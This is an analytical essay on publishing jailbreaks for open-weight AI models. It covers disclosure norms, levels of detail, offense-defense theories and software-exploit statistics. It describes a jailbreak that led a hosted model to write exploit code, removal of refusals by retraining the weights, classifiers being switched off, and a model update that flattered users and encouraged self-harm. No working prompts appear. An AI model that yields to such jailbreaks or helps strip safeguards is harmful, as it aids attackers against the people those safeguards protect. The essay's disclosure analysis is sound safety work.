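# Publishing Jailbreak Techniques for Open-Weight AI Models

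## Why a jailbreak of an open-weight model cannot be patched

A jailbreak is a technique that makes an AI model give help its safeguards are meant to prevent, such as advice on building a weapon or code for a cyberattack. People who find jailbreaks, including academics, security companies and hobbyists, have to decide whether to publish them, when, and in how much detail. People who find flaws in ordinary software customarily tell the vendor, wait for the fix, and then publish. This works reasonably well for a hosted model, which runs only on the servers of its developer or a provider, but badly for an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter, because no fix reliably reaches the copies that people already have.

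### Weights, trained refusals and filters

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights or parameters, more than a trillion of them in the largest models. Training adjusts these numbers until the model produces useful text, and afterwards they determine how it responds to any input. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can therefore run the model. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, distinguishes hosted models from open-weight ones by how much control the developer keeps. The developer of a hosted model can change the system, limit access, shut it down, and monitor how customers use it. Once someone downloads open weights, the developer has no more control over that copy than over any other file on that person's computer.

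Safeguards can be in a model's weights or around the model. To build them into the weights, the developer continues training the model on examples of harmful requests until it declines them on its own. The main kind of safeguard around a model is a classifier, a smaller AI system that reads the user's request or the model's answer and blocks the exchange if it looks harmful. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company, which develops the Claude models, revised one of these classifiers. Staff rewrote the rules on what to block and what to allow, prepared new training data from those rules, and retrained the classifier on that data. This can be done without changing the main model's weights.

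Two models released in June 2026 show that the layers can be separated. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), both are the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted for the second group. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that when a classifier fired on Fable 5, the system passed the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that lacks the reasoning ability to complete the riskiest tasks. Anthropic tuned the classifiers to err on the side of blocking and said they fired in under 5% of sessions on average.

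A jailbreak may get past the trained refusals, the classifiers or both. A narrow jailbreak unlocks a specific behavior and little else, while a universal one unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviors.

### A report on a hosted model: Claude Fable 5

Before Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours looking for ways past the safeguards. Within three days of the release, the US government learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

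On June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic complied, but in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published the same day, it argued that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users.

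Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier to target the behavior in the Amazon report. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also causes more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 was back online worldwide on July 1 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

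We partly rely on Anthropic's word for how serious the jailbreak was. The company tested eight other models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were very strong, but this does not establish whether the original finding was minor. The case is also unusual because a legal order forced the shutdown. A developer would more often update its classifiers while the service keeps running.

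The 99% figure covers only one technique, and Anthropic itself considers it probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimated that sophisticated attackers succeed around half the time when they have ten attempts. Even for a hosted model, the word "patch" slightly overstates what a classifier does. It learns to recognize a kind of request, but somebody may find a variation it misses, so the problem isn't removed for good as a coding error can be.

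Still, the new classifier covered every Fable 5 user as soon as the service returned, and nobody could keep running the June 9 version on their own hardware. Anthropic also required 30 days' retention of Fable 5 customer data so it could study jailbreaks and shut down attacks. It could also loosen the safeguards later. On August 7 it deployed a retrained biology classifier that, in its tests, cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%.

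### The same report on an open-weight model

If the Amazon researchers had found their technique in an open-weight model instead, the developer could have trained the same classifier in the same two weeks and installed it on its own servers. The classifier would not have affected copies of the model that people had already downloaded.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. It could stop offering the file, which would make the model harder to get, but it has no reliable way to stop people from using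 and sharing the copies they already have. Developers of open-weight models also have no central logs they can check to see whether anyone has used a reported jailbreak.

Publishing the new classifier alongside the weights protects against misuse only when someone other than the would-be misuser controls the machine. Casper and colleagues point out that anyone running the model can trivially switch such a filter off.

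The user can also change the model itself through weight modification, which means altering a downloaded model's parameters so that it no longer refuses. Casper and colleagues hold that enough additional training can undo the safeguards of any model. Developers are working on defenses inside the weights, but on this view those defenses can only make removal harder. Users can also download models that others have already modified. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, count thousands of versions with the safeguards removed on Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models, including hundreds derived from gpt-oss.

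This last fact counts both against and for publication. A fix to the trained refusals can be undone, but a person with a copy stripped of those refusals does not need a jailbreak and may learn little of use from a published one. The jailbreak matters more to someone who can only type into a product that another party runs.

A jailbreak differs from an ordinary software vulnerability in who wants the fix. Companies leave servers unpatched for years, and security researchers publish vulnerabilities anyway, but the owner of a vulnerable server is usually the person an attacker would harm, and so has a reason to install the update, however late. The person running an open-weight model may be the one who wants to jailbreak it. Even if the developer released corrected weights and every honest user installed them, the copies that worry people most would remain unchanged.

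The Chinese company Moonshot AI began serving its model Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and published the weights on July 27. During those eleven days, it could have responded to a jailbreak report much as Anthropic did. After that, it could change little beyond its own service and future models. Size somewhat slows the spread of the largest models, since a model with 2.8 trillion parameters will not run on home hardware. *Guardrails Under Test* calls this a logistics barrier rather than a safety property, because it disappears once someone with enough hardware offers a version without safeguards as a service.

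### What can still change

After a model's weights are released, its developer can still change the successor model, companies can change the copies they host, deployers can change the filters they add, and people can choose a different model.

A developer that knows about a jailbreak can train its next model to resist it, and that model is the first in which anyone can correct the flaw at source. It takes new tests to find out whether the training worked, and one result suggests that testing the old jailbreak alone is not enough. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that a jailbreak that breaks one model may fail on another trained from scratch on the same data recipe. So if the old jailbreak fails on the new model, the developer may have fixed the weakness, or the new training run may have moved it. The models trained for the study had 1 billion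 parameters or fewer, so the effect could differ in larger ones.

Hosted copies of an open-weight model can be protected like any other hosted model. Many people use the model through an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own hardware and sells access, instead of downloading the weights. The provider can put a classifier in front of the model, replace the model with its successor or stop serving it. Few people can run very large models themselves, so for those models these measures may cover much of the use. But several providers may serve the same model, each with its own policy, and the developer can fix only its own service.

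Deployers, the companies and people who run an open-weight model inside a product, can add their own filters. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), a study of vulnerabilities in open models, recommends that they use layered protections and warns of operational and ethical risks for those who do not. A bank that builds a customer chatbot on open weights controls the server, so its customers cannot switch the filter off. But to add the right filter, the bank has to know that the jailbreak exists and roughly how it works, and a researcher who discloses the jailbreak privately is unlikely to notify the bank.

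A deployer can also pick a different model, and the choice makes a difference. *Guardrails Under Test* presents a pilot in which the organization Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. Falcon3, a model from Abu Dhabi, and Anthropic's Claude were graded safest, and the authors concluded that whether a model was open or closed did not explain how well it did. The pilot asked single questions and used no jailbreaks, so it measures how readily models refuse by default, not how well they resist attack. A deployer who cares about resistance also needs published results from jailbreak tests.

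All four remedies protect people who want protection. None of them restrains somebody who keeps an old copy on private hardware.

### Full disclosure, coordinated disclosure and embargo

Full disclosure means publishing all the details without waiting for a fix. Researchers may choose it to warn everyone equally or to force a slow vendor to act. Coordinated disclosure means telling the affected developer first and publishing after a fix or an agreed delay. During that delay, called the embargo, the researcher and the developer keep the flaw from the public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, trace the practice to computer security, where the CERT Coordination Center has received reports and coordinated fixes between vendors since 1988. Embargoes in that field traditionally lasted a few months.

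Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the same system for AI, and their argument relies on companies usually being able to fix a jailbreak once they know about it. That is true of the hosted models they mostly discuss. With open weights, an embargo can still run until the main providers have installed filters, until the successor model comes out, or until a set date. Any of these might be a sensible end point, but choosing one means judging how many people a delay can still help. When the embargo ends, the jailbreak will still work on old copies of the model as well as it did when it was reported.

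### How much detail to publish

Researchers also choose what to publish. The options run roughly from the least usable to the most.

| Level | What the researcher releases | What a reader still needs to misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | A statement that a model has a flaw, perhaps with a success rate | The whole technique |
| General class | The broad family to which the technique belongs | The specific method and its wording |
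| Method | A description of how the technique works | Working prompts, found by trial and error |
| Working prompts | The exact text that succeeded | Access to the model |
| Code | A program that produces or sends such prompts | Some skill to set it up |
| Packaged tool | Ready-made software with instructions | Very little skill |
| Modified weights | A copy of the model that no longer refuses | Hardware to run it, or someone who hosts it |

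Operational detail is material that lets a reader reproduce the jailbreak. Working prompts clearly qualify, and a sufficiently exact description of a method can come close. A prompt published too early for a hosted model becomes much less useful once the developer updates the classifier, but a prompt for an open-weight model stays useful for as long as people keep copies of the model. For open-weight models, how much detail to publish therefore matters more than when to publish it.

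Researchers already differ in how much they publish about jailbreaks. MLCommons, an industry body that runs AI benchmarks, publishes anonymized results from its jailbreak test but withholds the attack strings, citing cybersecurity norms. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of hosted models from three companies, names the general kinds of framing that worked but leaves out the exact prompts. Its author notified no vendor, saying the class of attack was already well known. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) gives the public its test protocol and sanitized prompts, while peer reviewers and the affected providers can see full transcripts under restrictions. The researchers can also give both groups a cryptographic commitment, a kind of digital seal that lets an auditor check that everyone received the same data.

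A researcher can release material from a high level on the list and withhold material from a lower one. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* released its code and the weights of the models it trained, but left out the models' responses and identified each prompt only by a number and its source. All the prompts came from collections that were already public.

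## Theories of when publication helps defenders more than attackers

The same description of a jailbreak can help a bank write a filter against it and help a fraudster try it on the bank's chatbot. Scholars of law, politics and AI have tried to work out when publication helps defenders more than attackers. Most were considering other problems, such as software bugs or terrorism, so applying their theories to released weights takes some care.

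### When secrecy protects

Computer security experts say that there is no security through obscurity, meaning that a system isn't safe if its safety depends on nobody knowing how it works. Soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. The legal scholar Peter Swire contrasted the two slogans in *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004), a message to a mailing list on full disclosure. The paper he was announcing, *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), argues that each can be right in its own setting. Programmers struggle to keep software flaws secret, and they can fix the code when an outsider points one out. An army learns little from outsiders' comments on where it laid its mines, while the enemy would learn a great deal from a map of them.

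*Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) identifies how much an attacker learns from each attack as one variable in the model. On this variable, released weights look more like software than like a minefield, because someone with a downloaded model can try thousands of prompts on a private machine, read every answer, and adjust. Secrecy about a jailbreak therefore protects an open-weight model less than it protects a hosted one, whose developer can watch for repeated attempts.

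Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, studied when a government should release information that terrorists could also use. Some information, such as data on the loads carried by power lines, helps anyone search for undiscovered weak points. The government should usually release it if officials and outside experts together find and fix weak points faster than terrorists find them. Releasing information about a weakness the government already knows about makes an attack more likely, because terrorists may learn of the weakness, but it can also make the attack less likely to succeed. Shapiro and Siegel favor release when it would improve defenses a lot, when terrorists probably already know about the weakness, and when the public backlash after an attack would be small.

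They suggest asking whether a casual observer could spot the weakness. Anyone can see trains carrying dangerous chemicals near the US Capitol, so terrorists learn little from public discussion of them. If airport swabs missed a certain explosive, finding out would take substantial research, so the government should keep it secret.

A jailbreak is a known weakness in a known target, and some jailbreaks are easy to find, which favors publication. But it is doubtful how much defenses would improve, since nobody can improve the copies on attackers' own machines. Shapiro and Siegel note that publicity can also make private companies spend more on safety, a benefit that doesn't depend on repairing existing systems. US power companies made a serious effort to stockpile spare transformers only after many articles about how long replacements would take. A developer embarrassed by a published jailbreak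 might likewise work harder on the safety of its next model.

### The Shevlane and Dafoe framework

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) followed a dispute about GPT-2, an early text generator. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions for fear of misuse and called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics also appealed to computer security practice. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model to show that a malicious group could too, and one of them complained that software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing.

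Shevlane and Dafoe thought both sides of the debate relied too heavily on conclusions from computer security. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because programmers can write a patch in weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. In fields where these conditions don't hold, publication may not help defenders in the same way. They therefore broke the question into factors that researchers can check for each field.

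Shevlane and Dafoe start with counterfactual possession, the chance that attackers would get the knowledge without the publication. Attackers may discover it themselves or pass it to one another. Discovery is comparatively easy when the weights are released, and thousands of modified models already in circulation are more useful to many attackers than a jailbreak. But Shevlane and Dafoe warn against looking only at the most capable attackers, such as state agencies. Many other would-be attackers have less talent and computing power, and may depend on what researchers publish.

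To use a published technique, attackers also have to come across the paper, understand it, and supply whatever it leaves out. Hardware matters too. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the risk of misuse of the largest open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced attackers. Even defensive research can help attackers, because a detailed account of a filter may show what it misses.

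Combining these two factors, Shevlane and Dafoe find that a publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. They call this middle band the "Goldilocks zone", and its range depends on what the researcher releases. A deep scientific insight extends it to more capable attackers, since even they might not have had the idea. Ready-made code extends it to people with hardly any skill.

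Publishing a jailbreak for an open-weight model does little for the most capable attackers, because they can run a copy with modified weights instead. It mainly helps people who can only paste a prompt into somebody else's product, and working prompts help them far more than a description of the method does.

Publishing a jailbreak helps defenders less if they would have found it anyway. They already know that models can be jailbroken, but news of a specific technique may still help them, because a model can have many hidden weaknesses and a deployer can't guess which one attackers will use.

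The benefit then depends on how many more people will look for a solution. Open weights help because outside researchers can study the model's internal workings as well as its answers. In *To Disclose or Not?*, Nizovtsev and Thursby use game theory to reach a related result for software. They find that full public disclosure can be a rational strategy for users trying to minimize their own losses, and that society gains more from it when users can write fixes without too much effort. They count this as an argument for open-source software. The argument partly applies to open-weight models, since deployers can add filters themselves, though a small company may not know how to build a good one.

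Publication can also help people find a solution only if one exists. Shevlane and Dafoe distinguish weaknesses that a superficial change can remove from those built into the fundamentals of a system. Adding a filter is a superficial change that often works. Trained refusals seem to have the deeper kind of weakness, since retraining may just move it. The benefit to defenders also depends on whether they can detect an attack, which they can do on hosted copies of a model but not on private machines.

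Finally, a fix has to reach everyone affected. A website's operator can fix it once for everyone, whereas owners of flawed master-key locks would have to replace them building by building. Open-weight models fall between these cases. A large inference provider can protect all its customers in a day, but as Tse and colleagues point out, an update to the model itself works only if downstream developers choose to adopt it.

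Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. Their main reason doesn't fully apply to jailbreaks. They were thinking of AI that exploits social habits, such as the voice imitation criminals used to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone. People recognize one another by voice, and no patch will change that. A jailbreak exploits a digital system, so it is more like a software bug. The pessimistic conclusion may still hold for private copies of released weights, but for a different reason, which is that fixes don't reach those copies. Their framework is more favorable to publication when the model runs on a deployer's server. It also considers only security, and other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress, could decide a close case.

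### An illustrative calculation

A simple formula shows how the attackers' side of this framework fits together:

Cost of publication = N × a × (1 − q) × T × h

N is the number of would-be misusers, and a is the share of them able to use the paper. Counterfactual possession, q, is the chance that such a person would have had an equivalent anyway. T is the number of months the jailbreak remains useful, and h is the harm one misuser does per month.

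As a hypothetical example, suppose there are 1,000 would-be misusers, a fifth of them can use the paper, and each of those does one unit of harm a month. Suppose also that a hosted model is exposed for 20 days before the developer fixes it, and an open-weight model for 18 months, which is a guess at how long it stays in wide use.

| Chance of having an equivalent anyway (q) | Exposure (T) | Cost in units of harm |
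|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 days | about 67 |
| 0.5 | 18 months | 1,800 |
| 0.98 | 18 months | 72 |

When q is 0.5, the lack of a patch makes publication 27 times as harmful, but when q is 0.98, the harm falls almost to that of the patched model. Someone who accepts everything in the previous section about irreversible release can therefore still see little harm in publishing if they think nearly every attacker already has a modified model, but will find the same publication reckless if they think half of attackers depend on the paper.

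Publication is worthwhile on security grounds only if it prevents more harm than it causes. Harm that a private report would also have prevented doesn't count toward the benefit. If the researcher could privately tell the developer and the main providers, the improvements they would then make are excluded. Suppose that publication would help other deployers prevent 300 units of harm. At a q of 0.98, it would cause 72 units of harm, so the researcher should publish. At 0.9, it would cause 360, so the researcher should not. Few people could say with confidence which value is right, but the decision depends on it. Tests of attacker uplift, meaning what a publication lets attackers do beyond what they could already do, can narrow the range.

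An average value of q can also be misleading. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 can get a modified model and have a q of 0.98, while the other 100 can only send prompts to other people's products and have a q of 0.5. The total harm over 18 months is about 245 units, of which the smaller group accounts for 180. Deployers could reduce the harm from this group by installing filters, which would shorten T for the people who need the jailbreak most.

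The formula probably overstates the harm from a long exposure because it holds q constant, even though more attackers would find the technique on their own over 18 months. But it could understate the harm if publicity attracts people who had never thought of misusing a model, which would raise N.

### Does one more paper matter?

Researchers sometimes defend publishing a technique by saying that another group will soon publish it or that most of it is already in the literature. Both claims imply that q is close to 1. *ADVERSA* relies on the second claim to justify not notifying vendors, but withholds the exact prompts because they could help attackers without a matching benefit to research. A paper can add almost nothing to the existing literature when it describes a technique in general terms, yet still give attackers something useful if it includes the exact prompts.

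Shevlane and Dafoe reject both defenses. They say a researcher should set aside what colleagues have published or will publish, and ask which decision the whole field should adopt. To see why, using the numbers above, suppose attackers have a 98% chance of getting an equivalent because many researchers publish, but would have only a 50% chance if none did. Each author who takes the other papers for granted correctly calculates that their own adds only 72 units of harm, but publishing all of them adds 1,800.

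Shevlane and Dafoe also want researchers to judge a line of work by where it is heading. When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, some critics said the model was harmless because its output was hard to steer toward a chosen message. By the time Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper, researchers had begun to remove that limitation. A jailbreak that works only occasionally today could similarly lead to a reliable one.

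The case for measuring marginal risk comes from the debate about releasing models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define marginal risk as how much open models increase misuse beyond what closed models or existing technologies, such as web search, already allow. Without this comparison, a critic can blame a model for giving out information that anyone could look up. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven kinds of misuse and found that past studies mostly hadn't made the comparison clearly.

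*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their method. An analyst specifies the threat, assesses the risk and the defenses that exist without open models, presents evidence of the added risk, considers how hard that risk is to defend against, and states the remaining uncertainty. A researcher could apply the same steps to a jailbreak paper. They might find that nobody has good evidence either way, though, and a lack of evidence for added risk doesn't show that the risk is low.

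The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different parts of q. A new rule can't recall the papers and modified models that people have already downloaded, so those reasonably count as part of the baseline. A rule among researchers also won't bind the hobbyists and criminals who strip refusals from models, and Shevlane and Dafoe's own framework includes what attackers discover and share among themselves. But the field does control which papers it publishes from now on, and an author who uses those future papers as an excuse to publish is assuming that the field will make no better choice.

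This also means that a general rule needn't require complete secrecy. Under *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), the public doesn't see the attacks, but developers learn in general terms how a model failed, and authorized auditors can see the full evidence under controlled conditions. Developers don't get the test prompts, partly so that they can't tune a model to pass the test without making it more robust.

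### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why a field that leaves each researcher to decide alone will publish too much, even if everyone means well. Suppose ten researchers have independently found the same jailbreak, and that publishing it in full would do more harm than good. Each weighs the matter honestly but has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. In general, if N people each have a probability p of making the mistake, the chance that at least one makes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

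Researchers' estimates of a publication's value vary around the true value, and the most optimistic researcher is the one who publishes. This resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the prize. If publication is beneficial, it helps that many people can publish, because one overcautious researcher can't delay it.

The 65% figure assumes that the ten make their errors independently. Researchers who trained in the same places and read the same guidance may well make the same errors, and if all ten made the same judgment, the chance would drop back to 10%. Career rewards for being first could raise it again.

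Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity," under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They could talk to the others first, although discussing a jailbreak may itself spread it. They could also discount their own judgment. A researcher who seems to be the only one in favor of publishing should ask why the others held back, and require a larger expected benefit before going ahead. Or they could defer to a law, a custom or a majority vote, whatever they privately think. Biologists did something like this in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until they agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference the following year.

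Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents whom their contemporaries would have outvoted. Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues, for example, presumably opposed leaking the Pentagon Papers, a secret US government study of the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue that the historical record doesn't clearly support conformity. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that defiance may have done good mainly because past societies were too deferential. That deference may have gone, since scientists now win prizes for originality.

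Conformity has another limit for jailbreaks, because the same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If any one of ten people could block a useful warning, and each had a 10% chance of wrongly doing so, someone would block it 65% of the time. Giving the developer, the researcher's employer and a conference committee each a veto could suppress findings that deployers need.

### The implant whose maker no longer exists

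Apart from the consequences of disclosure, people who rely on a flawed product may have a right to know about the flaw, whether or not knowing helps them. Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023) isolate this issue with a thought experiment in *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*. Researchers find a vulnerability in a wireless medical implant that adds ten years to a patient's life. The manufacturer has gone out of business and no one can update the device, but patients still use it and new patients still receive it. The researchers can either tell everyone about the vulnerability or tell no one.

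In a scenario from Kohno and colleagues, a medical implant has a flaw that nobody will ever exploit, and disclosing it would teach the field nothing. A utilitarian, who wants the best overall outcome for people's well-being, should keep quiet, because frightened patients might have the implant removed and lose ten years of life, or keep it and live in fear of an attack that will never come. A follower of Kant should disclose the flaw, because patients have a right to informed consent and the researchers would violate it by deciding for them, even if most patients would rather not know.

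An open-weight model resembles the implant in that the flaw stays in every existing copy, but both stipulations fail because people do exploit jailbreaks and a published one may teach other researchers something. Once attacks are possible, the utilitarian has to make an estimate like the one above, and the Kantian has to consider the rights of people whom the attackers would harm. The right to know also supports some levels of detail better than others. A hospital choosing a chatbot needs to know that the model has a serious weakness and what kind it is, but it can make an informed choice without the exact prompt.

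Kohno and colleagues judge each action by its own consequences, which philosophers call act utilitarianism. Rule utilitarians instead ask which rule would produce the best results if people generally followed it, and they may accept a bad outcome in one case for the sake of the rule. Shevlane and Dafoe's test for publications is close to this approach. Virtue ethicists ask whether the researchers habitually consider harm, and discourse ethicists ask whether they reached the decision through a fair discussion open to everyone. The Menlo Report, a 2012 guide to ethics in computing research, combines principles such as respect for persons and avoiding harm. These two principles conflict in the implant case, so researchers who follow the guide still need a way to decide between them.

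*NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) applies the dilemma to language model security and describes a middle option. Researchers with no vendor to work with can limit disclosure to a computer emergency response team (an organization that handles security incidents) or another trusted group. Kohno and colleagues had ruled this out by assuming that any group large enough to be useful would leak the information.

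Shapiro and Siegel are also skeptical of selective sharing. It works best when the person with the information knows exactly who needs it. Many of the US security officials they surveyed complained that they couldn't get information they needed for their work. With an open-weight model, a researcher can easily identify the developer and the biggest inference providers, but not the many smaller deployers.

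## Statistics on published software exploits

The calculation in the previous section requires numbers that are hard to get for jailbreaks, but computer security researchers have collected similar numbers for software since the early 2000s. They count attacks on computers and compare the counts for secret, published and patched flaws, or for flaws with and without published exploit code (a program or instructions that show how to use the flaw). Most of these researchers rely on the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, a public catalog that gives each known flaw a number and a publication date.

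### Attack rates before and after publication

In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) studied attacks on honeypots, which are computers connected to the internet only to attract attackers. A honeypot has no legitimate users, so attacks on it are easy to pick out. The researchers took traffic records from 14 honeypots, covering nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003, and matched them to the attack signatures of 328 randomly chosen flaws. They classed each flaw as secret, published without a patch, or published with one.

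In the simplest comparison, publishing a flaw was associated with 0.74 more attacks per machine per day than keeping it secret. Patching a flaw that was already public was associated with 0.48 fewer attacks. Patching a secret flaw, which also reveals it, was associated with 0.25 more, though this increase could easily be due to chance. Attackers seem to learn from patches, since the first attack came an average of 16 days after a flaw was published with a patch, and 40 days after one was published without a patch.

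The patching results depend on the method. In a regression that gave each flaw its own baseline but ignored how much time had passed, patched flaws drew slightly more attacks than unpatched public ones. When Arora and colleagues added the time since publication and since the patch, patching a known flaw again reduced attacks. The publication result is more reliable because publication raised attacks in all three analyses, but the data are thin, since attackers used only 44 of the 328 flaws. Honeypots also miss attacks aimed at a particular organization, and they record attempted attacks rather than damage.

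In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), Mitra and Ransbotham compared flaws that went through full disclosure with those that went through limited disclosure, another name for coordinated disclosure. They had far more data, with 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms (*Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?*, 2016). The alerts date from 2006 and 2007, according to Bhattacharya's summary of the paper.

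Under full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more firms, and a firm not yet attacked was more likely to be attacked on any given day. The effect was larger when many other flaws were being disclosed, perhaps because attackers strike when security staff are busy. Attacks also started and ended sooner under full disclosure, but the total number was about the same under both kinds of disclosure. An earlier version of the analysis, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, found slightly fewer attacks in total under full disclosure.

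Mitra and Ransbotham attribute the early end of attacks to countermeasures. This is a plausible inference from the attackers' behavior, because attackers stop exploiting a flaw when it no longer works, so stopping sooner probably means that defenders acted sooner. But attackers who start earlier may also run out of easy targets earlier. Mitra and Ransbotham conclude only that full disclosure has a drawback that defenders can plan for, not that limited disclosure is better.

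### Exploit code and the attacks that follow

Researchers and hackers publish exploit code for only a small share of flaws. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) covers 75,807 flaws over six years and reports public exploits for 3,164 of them. About 4.1% of flaws had public code within a year. Where code appeared, the median time was two days, but some came much later, which raised the mean to 91 days. The odds of a public exploit varied widely by type of flaw but rose only slightly with severity score.

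Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7* (2021) contains the harshest criticism of publishing exploit code. Kenna sold software that helps companies decide which flaws to fix first, partly by predicting which ones attackers will use. It commissioned the report and supplied data on nearly 500 organizations that used its platform. Fortinet, a firewall maker, shared data on attacks. The analysis was done by the Cyentia Institute, a research firm that produces such reports with security vendors.

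The sample was nearly 60,000 flaws published from 2017 to 2020. Converted to a round 10,000 flaws, Kenna's percentages look like this:

| | Attacks observed | No attacks observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit code published | 130 | 520 | 650 |
| No known exploit code | 240 | 9,110 | 9,350 |

Attackers used a fifth of the flaws with published code, but fewer than 3% of the others. Even so, about two thirds of the flaws they used (240 of 370) had no known published code. Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start* reported this as two thirds of observed exploitations, which makes published code sound less important than it was, because the figure counts flaws, not attacks. Among flaws that attackers used, those with published code drew nearly 15 times as much activity on average, at six times as many organizations. At that ratio, the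 130 flaws with published code would account for about 89% of the total activity.

An attacker can exploit some flaws without code, by typing commands into a web form. Kenna therefore repeated the comparison for flaws that let an attacker run programs on a remote computer, and the gap grew to nearly 30-fold.

Kenna also compared flaws whose exploit code came out before the patch with those whose code came out after it. Exploitation came an average of 98 days earlier in the first group, with a median of 90. Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure?* (2020) reports that the previous year's edition had put the gap at 47 days. The gap widens the longer the analysts follow the flaws.

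Kenna found that organizations took an average of 63 days to fix flaws in the first group and 53 days in the second. This contradicts supporters' claim that early publication pushes organizations to act faster. For the first group, security companies were also slower to produce detection signatures, the patterns that their products use to recognize an attack. Kenna concluded that releasing exploit code before a patch, and perhaps releasing it at all, helps attackers more than defenders.

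### Attractive flaws, visible attacks and late patches

None of these researchers could choose at random which flaws to publish, so the flaws they compared may have differed from the start. A flaw that gives full control of widely used software attracts both researchers who want recognition and criminals who want access. Attackers would probably have used it more than an obscure flaw even if nobody had published exploit code. Sometimes the attacks come first, and researchers write exploit code after learning about them. Some of the 15-fold difference must come from these causes, but Kenna's report doesn't make it possible to determine how much. Restricting the comparison to remote attacks removes one difference between the flaws, but not differences in how many machines run the software.

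Published code also makes attacks easier to detect. Security companies can use it to write signatures, while attacks built in private may go unrecorded. Kenna raised this possibility in 2020 and tested it a year later. If signatures were revealing attacks that were already under way, detections should have jumped when the signatures came out. For 17% of exploited flaws, somebody detected an attack on the day the signature came out. But that day accounted for less than 0.2% of all recorded activity, so most of the recorded attacks do seem to have come later. The test misses attacks for which nobody wrote a signature. Published code also goes into legitimate testing tools, so some of the recorded activity may be companies testing their own defenses.

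Allodi (2015), in *The Heavy Tails of Vulnerability Exploitation?*, analyzed 75.7 million attacks on 374 flaws and found that fewer than 10% of the flaws accounted for more than 90% of the attacks. When attacks are this concentrated, a few heavily attacked flaws could produce much of a 15-fold difference in means.

Another problem with the 98-day figure is that Kenna's chart counts time from the release of the patch. Suppose attacks on two flaws both begin 30 days after publication, but the vendor patches one flaw on the day of publication and the other 60 days later. Counted from the patch, attacks on the first flaw begin on day 30 and attacks on the second on day −30, a 60-day difference even though the attackers moved at the same speed. Many of the flaws whose exploit code came out before the patch were probably patched late, so some of the 98 days may result from counting from the patch.

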